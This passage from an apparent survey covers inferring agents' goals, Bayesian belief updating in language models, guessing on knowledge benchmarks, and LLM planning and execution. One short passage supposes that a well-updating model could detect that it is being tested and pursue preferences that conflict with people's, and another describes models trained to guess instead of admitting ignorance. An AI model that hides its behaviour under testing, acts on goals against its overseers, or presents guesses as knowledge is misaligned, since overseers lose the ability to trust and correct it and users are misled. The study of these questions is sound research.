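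The interventions in the table don't avoid the problem, because a complete policy already includes what the agent does after someone removes the delay or states the probability. The misinformed agent's switch to B also fits a purely reactive rule of taking A until someone mentions 0.8 and then taking B. The switch is evidence of a false belief only if the observer assumes that the agent wants money and that stating the probability changes nothing except its beliefs.

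Simplicity is only a weak reason to reject the three extreme readings, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter do. Given the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the three readings. Each reading is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The reactive reading doesn't need a long list of situations and responses, since its program can use the shortest code that generates the policy.

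A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and we add very little code. So for any sensible account of what someone wants, an almost equally simple account says they want the opposite and are systematically bad at getting it.

As with universal intelligence, the result depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They argue informally that a sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than for wine.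 Such an account also depends on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and sometimes change when the same person reconsiders.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. But the theorem concerns behaviour, so it leaves open what researchers might learn by reading plans from a model's internal activity.

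### Beliefs and the value of outcomes

Beliefs and values can be hard to separate even in an agent with no biases. Formalists appeal to theorems like Leonard Savage's, which applies to an agent choosing between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as whether it rains. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine unique probabilities for it, but only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

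Suppose a farmer can choose between option A, which pays him 6 euros whatever happens, and option B, which pays him 10 euros only if the harvest is good. He knows that the chance of a good harvest is 0.8. He will spend the money after the harvest, and a euro will be worth four times as much to him if the harvest fails, because he will be poor. If a euro after a good harvest is worth 1, option A is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 × 4 = 9.6 and option B is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so he chooses A.

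An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to the farmer will misread his beliefs. The farmer correctly believes that a good harvest has a probability of 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, but a euro is worth four times as much to him after a bad harvest. He therefore gives a euro the same weight in both cases (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). The observer will conclude that he thinks the two harvests equally likely, and every bet he makes on the harvest will support that conclusion. His choices are the same as those of a misinformed agent who does think the harvests equally likely and values every euro the same.

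Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general problem. Let μ(*s*) be the agent's real probability for state *s*, and let *u<sub>s</sub>* be its utility function in that state. For any other probabilities μ̃ that give every state some chance, an act *f* has the same expected utility if the utilities are rescaled to compensate:

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s)) = \sum_s \tilde{\mu}(s)\left[\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\,u_s(f(s))\right]$$

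The term in square brackets is the new utility. Each act has the same value under both descriptions, so choices between acts cannot show which description is right. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the usual practice of giving outcomes the same utility in every state "arbitrary and untestable".

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli discusses a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure her or kill her. If her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him, he will never pay for a bet that she dies, and Savage's method will give her death a probability of zero. If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, the method will put her chance of survival at two thirds. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms in both cases, so an observer has no sign of the mistake. The problem is easier to notice if her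 death would make him more cautious with money or make him dislike it, because his bets then violate one of the axioms.

The economist Robert Aumann put a case like this to Savage in a letter. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early view that the problem doesn't matter if the aim is to predict choices between acts, because any description that predicts them will do. But an investor who consults a property expert wants to know what the expert actually believes about future prices, not which house the expert will buy. Anyone who asks whether a poor decision came from bad beliefs or unusual values also needs to know what the decision-maker actually believed.

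Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For example, the observer could ask Mr Smith how he would bet if the chance of success were some stated number. Tsakas instead keeps to ordinary bets but adds a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered. The husband joins a drug trial that gives him an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. If she cares whether he recovers but not which treatment he got, the observer can offer her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each bet, she compares sums of money in the same state of health, so the difference in money's value between the two states doesn't affect her choice.

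Suppose these bets show that she would think the placebo 25 per cent likely if her husband recovered and 56.25 per cent likely if he didn't. Weighted by her probabilities of those outcomes, the two figures must average to the known 50 per cent, so she must give him a 20 per cent chance of recovery in the trial as a whole. By Bayes' rule, she then gives him a 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1 chance of recovery on the placebo, which is also the chance she would give him if there were no trial. The method works only if she updates by Bayes' rule, believes the stated odds of getting the drug, and thinks the drug makes a difference. She also can't care about the treatment for its own sake, as she might if the drug had side effects. These assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

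### Biases as changes to one equation

Someone who wants to infer an agent's goals from imperfect behaviour can assume a particular kind of imperfection. *Human irrationality* does this systematically, starting from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of being in a situation *s* to an agent that plans perfectly:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

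For each action *a*, the agent considers every situation *s′* that might follow. It adds the immediate reward *r* to the value of the new situation, discounted by a factor γ, and weights the total by the probability *P*. It then takes the action with the highest result. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

- Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice produces random errors of the kind that inverse temperature measures.
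- Distorting *P* produces optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control.
- Distorting *r* produces loss aversion.
- Replacing the sum of present and future reward with the larger of the two produces an agent that cares only about the best moment of an experience.
- Lowering γ produces short-sightedness.

Three of the four agents fit this scheme. The short-sighted agent has γ = 0. If the delay is one step, it would choose B once γ rose above 0.75, because 8γ would then exceed 6. The misinformed agent has the wrong *P*, and the careless agent takes the maximum incorrectly. The fickle agent doesn't fit, because its reward changes between choosing and collecting, while *r* is fixed in the equation. An observer who assumed a fixed goal would have to treat its uncollected prizes as random errors.

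Because nobody knows real people's reward functions exactly, researchers tested inference on simulated people. They found that a bias can make someone's goals easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In one driving simulation, an observer watched a car merge into traffic and tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals, so the observer learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, so watching these short-sighted drivers gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right reward function.

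When the observer wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, the inferred goals could be worse than a guess made before seeing any behaviour. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough to do better, even if the observer misjudged its strength. The method therefore assumes that the true bias is close to one on the observer's list, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the goal stays the same. It avoids the impossibility theorem because the list excludes the extreme planners.

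### Learning the bias from data

A list of biases may leave out the one that matters. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to predict a simulated person's route from a map and a set of rewards. Each map was a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of the simulated people were overconfident about where a move would take them, and others gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Of the latter, "naive" planners didn't foresee that a small reward on the way would tempt them to stop, while "sophisticated" planners took a longer and riskier route to avoid the temptation. The fickle agent is naive in this sense. If it foresaw that it would abandon a quarter of its prizes, it would value B at 6 and have no reason to prefer B to A.

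Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to rule out the anti-rational reading, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer already knew the person's rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, the person was close to optimal, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

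| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last method inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better. On new maps, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Its planner and reward were both wrong but together fitted the behaviour well, as the impossibility theorem allows. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has identified someone's goals.

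Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner and assumed that the person was optimal, the score was higher than with either learning method for people who made no random errors, even if they had other biases. For an optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learning methods. But for an otherwise unbiased person who chose noisily, the exact planner's score fell to 8.7 per cent.

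### Agents and devices

All these methods assume that the behaviour comes from something with a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tested that assumption by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. They gave each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and used Bayes' rule to update on an object's path through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was in front of the object. In the agent models, the object took the best route to one of the balloons, except for an unknown share of mistaken steps.

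An object that ran in circles was classified as a device, with odds of more than 100 million to one. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of about 900 to one. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule explained the path even less well than a goal did.

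The comparison gives definite answers because Orseau and colleagues limited both sets of models. They allowed only four goals and gave every agent a correct map, so a false belief could appear only as a mistake or as a different goal. They recognised that if the device models included every possible program, some would carry out an agent's planning, and describing an agent as a device would add only the fixed length of the planning code to the description. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the purely reactive reading. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising programs for their running time as well as their length, and accepted that the answer depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

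In one path, an object headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When the agent models allowed the goal to change, model comparison identified the object as an agent with near certainty, but when they required a single goal throughout, the device models explained the path far better.

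## Belief updating

A rational agent can hold a false belief. The misinformed agent in the earlier example thought that option B paid out with probability 0.5, when the true figure was 0.8. That may have been a reasonable guess if it had never seen anyone choose B, but if it had watched B pay out 80 times in 100, it had failed to learn from what it saw. Belief updating is the step from evidence to belief, and its standard norm, Bayes' rule, specifies exactly how evidence should change a belief.

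### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. For a claim *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The first term on the right is the odds of the claim before the evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

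Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 0.2 probability of infection, and a test then gives a result that is four times as likely in infected patients as in uninfected ones. The odds she gives to infection start at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 4 makes them 4 to 4, so her new probability should be 0.5.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given result adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the doctor thought before. A colleague who gives the result half its proper weight adds half that amount, which is the same as multiplying the odds by 2 instead of 4. His odds become 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33. More evidence would narrow the gap, but slowly. After five independent results of this kind, her probability should be 0.996 and his would be 0.89.

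### What "good beliefs" can mean

People who praise an agent's beliefs may have any of these in mind:

- Coherence: its probabilities obey the laws of probability.
- Correct updating: its probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.
- Calibration: of the things to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent turn out to be true.
- Evidence-seeking: it looks for more evidence when that is worth the cost.

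The half-weight doctor is coherent, since his probabilities for infection and no infection, 0.33 and 0.67, add up to 1, but he updates wrongly. Someone can also change the odds correctly without being coherent. If she gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, and then sees clouds that are four times as likely when rain follows as when it doesn't, she might move to 0.96 and 0.24. The odds have changed by the right factor, but the probabilities still add up to 1.2.

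Calibration is also distinct from correct updating. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but ignores all evidence about that day's weather. The doctor who updates correctly may be badly calibrated. If half the patients at her clinic have the infection, her starting figure of 0.2 is too low, so she will say 0.5 after the test result when 80 per cent of the patients with that result are infected.

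An agent can update its beliefs well without seeking out evidence. The tea-drinker who thought her milk was 60 per cent likely to be sour does best, without checking, to drink her tea black, which has a value of 5. If sniffing the carton always reveals the truth, she can drink black tea when the milk is sour and add milk when it is fresh, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Sniffing is therefore worthwhile if the effort reduces that value by less than 2. She could still fail to open the carton, even if she responded perfectly to every smell that reached her.

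### How language models weigh evidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers can compute something like its degrees of belief without asking it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues did this with short passages in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). In one example, they compared the probabilities that "My favourite author is" would continue with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare. They then added a sentence in which the speaker expresses a preference for social observers, and measured how far the odds moved. To calculate how far the odds should have moved under Bayes' theorem, they measured the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's name.

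They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and context. The models came from five families, had up to 14.8 billion parameters, and had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The ten models for which they list detailed results moved in the right direction between 64 and 76 per cent of the time, but on average these models moved only 0.30 to 0.48 units of log-odds for every unit that Bayes' rule required. The best of them, a Qwen model at 0.48, was therefore close to the half-weight doctor.

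Imran and colleagues' main measure is the correlation between expected and actual updates. It rose steeply with model size (its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906). But the half-weight doctor would score a perfect 1 on this measure, because his updates are always exactly half the right size. Larger models were better at giving stronger evidence more weight, and most of them also came somewhat closer to the right size of update.

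Imran and colleagues mention a 2023 study that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they suspect that the study's way of counting errors penalised more confident models. They also found that models underreacted most when they assigned a sentence very low probability, so the choice of sentences may explain part of the shortfall. It is also unclear whether the probability a model assigns to a string of words is the belief it would act on.

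### Predictable changes of mind

Another test is whether an agent's opinion moves in a predictable direction on average, which can be checked without knowing how strong the evidence is. Suppose the doctor's test comes back positive for 80 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of others. If she starts with a probability of 0.2 that her patient is infected, she should expect a positive result with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A positive result would take her to 0.5 and a negative one to about 0.06. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 0.2, which is what she believes already. This is called the martingale property. A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its opinion will move on average, because if it could, it should have changed its opinion already.

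The half-weight doctor would end up at 0.33 or 0.11, for an average of about 0.18. He already thought the patient was healthy, and he can expect to become slightly more confident of it. On average, giving evidence too little weight looks like gradually becoming more confident in an existing opinion.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for such hardening in six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supported the claim. The martingale score is the slope of a line that uses the earlier rating to predict how much the rating then changes. It is positive if higher ratings tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

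The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. For the contested opinions, it averaged 0.103 per step, so two ratings that began 0.5 apart would be about 0.05 further apart one step later. For forecasts, it averaged only 0.037. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, although these scores were noisier.

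A score of zero does not establish good updating, because a model that never changed its mind would also get zero. Nor does a positive score necessarily indicate poor reasoning. If a model's first estimates are too close to 50 per cent, so that claims it puts at 0.7 turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time, good reasoning should raise them. He and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation in forecasting. The set-ups with scores further from zero also produced less accurate forecasts, and at a score of 0.04 the forecasts were worse than answering 50 per cent to every question. They found no such link for the conference papers, where answers were judged against a committee's decision. The study also covered only models' own reasoning, so it doesn't show how they would respond to new outside evidence.

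Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They could measure a model's confidence without letting it see its first answer, which is impossible with people. The models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and they tended to keep it. Yet they gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

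Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, agreement should multiply the model's odds by 4 and disagreement should divide them by 4, giving a probability of 0.90 or 0.37. The two changes are the same size in log-odds. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave much more weight to disagreement than to agreement. A single weight on evidence, like the doctor's one half, could not describe both this asymmetry and the models' tendency to keep their first answers.

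### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Training can improve a model's belief updating, at least on the task it was trained on. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. Each simulated customer has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the customer preferred.

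An ideal Bayesian assistant can solve this task by giving a probability to every possible set of preferences and updating after each round. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate this assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They trained another copy on the customers' true choices.

In tests with Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, the imitator made the same recommendation as the assistant 84 per cent of the time. The copy trained on true choices did so 69 per cent of the time, and the original model did little better than chance, which is 33 per cent. This comparison favours the imitator because it was trained to agree with the assistant, but its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the last choice 17 per cent, compared with 48 and 26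 per cent for the copy trained on true choices.

Learning from true answers works less well than learning from an assistant's guesses, probably because the true answers show little about how to use evidence. In round one, for example, nobody could work out the customer's first choice from the evidence available. The assistant's recommendation shows what someone should conclude from the evidence so far.

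Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple decoders to estimate each model's beliefs about the customer from its internal activity. They then put the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the imitator's agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84 to 86 per cent. The copy trained on true choices improved from 69 to 78 per cent, so it had information about the customer that it wasn't fully using.

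In another experiment, the researchers overwrote part of a model's internal activity with the pattern for a different belief and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The imitator scored 77 per cent and the other copy 52, where chance is about 50. Giving the other copy the imitator's belief patterns raised its score only to 61 per cent, so the two copies differed partly in their beliefs and partly in how they used them. To that extent, having beliefs and using them are causally separable, although the decoders had learned from the ideal assistant's beliefs and may have picked up information that the model never treated as a belief.

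It is less clear how far such training carries over to other tasks. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues saw better updating in shopping tasks as well as in recommendations. It adds that success in imitating a Bayesian assistant is evidence about the behaviour tested. That limit is reasonable, because learning a shopper's tastes is similar to learning a traveller's, and both are quite different from tasks such as diagnosing an infection.

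The flight customers also reveal their preferences whether or not the model asks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tested an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, on choosing its own questions. It picked the most informative question 30 per cent of the time when working out a hidden circuit, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when learning someone's taste by asking about pairs of films. It opened with the same pair in 38 per cent of the film conversations. Picking the best question is a strict standard, since the second best may be almost as good, but a model that often starts with the same pair is probably not choosing its questions carefully.

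The researchers also trained other models to imitate Llama, and these copied their teacher more closely than any of the models trained on Bayesian teachers copied theirs, because Llama was the easiest teacher to predict. Close imitation therefore doesn't show that the teacher was a good one.

### Guessing at unknown facts

An agent that doesn't know a fact can say so. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a benchmark for the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how often language models do this. The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the version in use since October 2026 has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. If a model fails to answer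 40 questions correctly and 20 of those responses are wrong answers, its rate is 50 per cent.

The rates differ greatly between leading models. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. The last column gives the firm's overall measure of ability, as of November 2026 for the first three models and late October for Argon:

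| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 50 |

Carbon and Opus have almost the same overall score, but Opus guessed more than four times as often. Argon has the lowest overall score of the four and guessed least. Far weaker models can also be cautious. The small LFM3-1.7B had a guessing rate of 8 per cent, and Artificial Analysis recorded 1 per cent for another, MiniCPM5-1B, on the previous version of the benchmark. The index even gives a 5 per cent weight to not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so it slightly favours cautious models.

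The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, also affects the guessing rate. All four models ran at their highest settings, which is "high" for Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and "max" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Carbon's guessing rate was only 4 per cent at medium effort, so it guessed more when it reasoned more. Changing the effort setting may change the guessing rate as much as switching from Argon to Carbon.

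A model can have a low guessing rate and still answer few questions correctly, since a program that always refused to answer would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12 per cent wrong, which makes its guessing rate roughly 57 per cent. Argon answered about 48 per cent correctly and 2 per cent wrongly. Someone who relied on Fable would learn many more facts than someone who relied on Argon, but also more falsehoods.

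The guessing rate also does not measure calibration. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, it should answer every question, for a net score of 20. But its guessing rate is 100 per cent, because all 40 of its failures are wrong answers.

Whether an agent answers a question depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, even a one per cent chance of being right is a reason to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most benchmarks have graded models this way, which gave companies an incentive to train them to attempt every question. A model that guesses a lot may therefore be a poor judge of its own knowledge, or it may judge it well and have learned to answer anyway. The rates alone don't show which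 is true, but they do show that restraint about unknown facts doesn't simply follow from overall ability.

### What better updating does for action

Better updating helps an agent choose the means to its ends. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence, because it can still choose what it would have chosen without looking. It expects to gain only if the evidence might change its choice. If the tea-drinker disliked milk, sniffing the carton wouldn't help her, because she would leave the milk out either way.

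Bayes' rule does not change an agent's goals. A host who dislikes his guest and wants to serve him a nasty cup of tea can sniff the milk to make sure it is sour. A good sense of smell is as useful to him as it is to a tea-drinker who wants fresh milk. If the milk turns out to be fresh, the host may oversteep the tea instead, but he still wants the drink to be nasty.

Updating can look like a change of goal when the goal refers to something the agent doesn't yet know. The ideal flight assistant might recommend the cheapest flight in round two and the fastest in round five. Its aim throughout is to find the flight the customer would prefer, and only its beliefs about her have changed.

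Imran and colleagues describe the implications for AI systems. A model that updates well should be easier to instruct, because it can infer what people want from less information. For the same reason, it is harder to hide things from the model, including the fact that it is being tested. If it also has coherent preferences, it will behave more like an agent that maximises expected utility. If those preferences conflict with what people want, better beliefs will make the model more effective at acting on its own preferences.

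## Planning, carrying out plans and making full use of ability

An agent with sound beliefs and a clear goal still has to find a plan, carry it out and make the effort. Suppose three people buy the same flat-pack wardrobe and none finishes it. One couldn't work out which panels to join first, another put a hinge on the wrong way round, and the third has built much harder furniture but stopped once the frame was standing. A test that checks only whether the wardrobe is finished would give all three the same score.

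### Planning

Planning is a search over sequences of actions that compares where each one would lead. A robot that can move in four directions has 4<sup>10</sup>, or just over a million, possible ten-move routes, so practical planners don't examine them all. A*, a common search method, keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. In a grid with walls, the estimate can be the distance to the goal if the walls weren't there. This is never more than the true distance, so A* always returns a shortest route.

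An agent can also produce a good sequence without searching. A commuter who changes trains at the same station every day no longer compares routes. A language model that has learned from thousands of wedding checklists could list the usual steps in the usual order without considering alternatives. The result may look exactly like a plan, and the difference shows only when the usual sequence would fail, for instance because the station is closed or the couple want to marry within a week.

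Early tests suggested that language models were poor planners. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from around 2024 that found that models lacked critical planning skills, including one whose title begins "LLMs still can't plan".

Some models of that period did better than others. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) tested two OpenAI models on choosing business projects within a budget over several quarters. Five of the tasks had one version in which a model could earn the maximum by choosing the best project each quarter, and a second in which it had to think ahead and keep its options open. GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly worse on the second version, but the change noticeably affected GPT-4o on only two of the five tasks.

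The models' written reasoning shows part of the difference. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, correctly predicted that a first project costing over $4,000 would restrict it to small projects for the next five quarters, but chose one anyway. GPT-4o avoided such projects to keep its later choices open.

Some language models can now plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way through grids with walls. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 attempts, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route.

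The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Fetching the key therefore looks like planning when there is a door but like a learned response when there isn't, and the model may well have been doing some of both.

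Its results in ordinary grids are just as hard to classify. In grids with no obstacles, all of its moves were on a shortest route, but in mazes only about two thirds were. Heading towards the goal is enough in an open grid, while the right route through a maze may start by leading away from it. The decline could come from an agent that searches and makes more mistakes when the search is harder, or from one that relies partly on a sense of direction. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on particular layouts.

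Arghal and colleagues also found that language-model agents, including leading ones, did poorly in grids where they could see only part of the map. They often walked back over the same ground. This task requires an agent to remember what it has seen, update its beliefs and plan, so a failure may have little to do with planning.

### Carrying out a plan

Long plans are difficult to execute even when every step is easy. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p<sup>t</sup>*. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

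$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

To find the length it completes 80 per cent of the time, replace 0.5 with 0.8:

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each row after the first has a tenth of the errors of the row above and about ten times the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to explain how AI progress can look slow on short tasks and fast on long ones. An agent whose accuracy per step rises from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent can complete tasks twice as long, but its score on a test of single steps would barely change.

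The formula assumes that mistakes are random, although a model may make certain mistakes on every attempt. It also leaves out correction. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right first time, and notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.9 per cent. It can then complete 693 steps half the time instead of 69, even though its first attempts are no better.

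To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues supplied both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they gave the next step of the plan by naming one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

They tested seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. The task required no planning, so better planning can't explain that advantage.

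A model with a constant success rate would need to get about 95 per cent of steps right to last 15 turns half the time. But the models started out better than that and got worse. The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the models' reactions to their own earlier mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

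Both explanations were partly right. Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record was clean, so size largely solved the problem of length. It did not solve the effect of earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

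Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. In models that didn't reason first, removing earlier turns from the record reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their answers did not fully eliminate it.

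Rewriting a model's record to include mistakes can make its execution worse while the plan stays the same. This is some evidence that planning and execution are causally separable, although a record full of mistakes might also have harmed the model's planning if it had been making its own plans. The effect of turning on reasoning is weaker evidence, because reasoning probably improves planning as well.

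Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn and get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. Among leading 2025 models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula gives an accuracy per step of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and about 99.81 per cent for Gemini. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, handled no more than six words.

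These results bear on another research group's 2025 argument that reasoning models give only an illusion of thinking, because they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in that study followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they must have known the plan and failed to execute it. This is convincing if one rule generates every step, but if later steps require new decisions, a good start doesn't show that the agent knew how to finish.

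Planning and execution are easy to separate by design. A few lines of ordinary code can add up the dictionary's numbers without a mistake, but they can't plan. A language model that writes and runs such code can hand over much of the execution, though it still has to call the right program with the right inputs. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are messier than theirs. An agent may have several good plans to choose from and may be able to undo its mistakes. On a long task, it may also lose track of the goal itself, which is called goal drift and is different from an execution error.

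### What a time horizon measures

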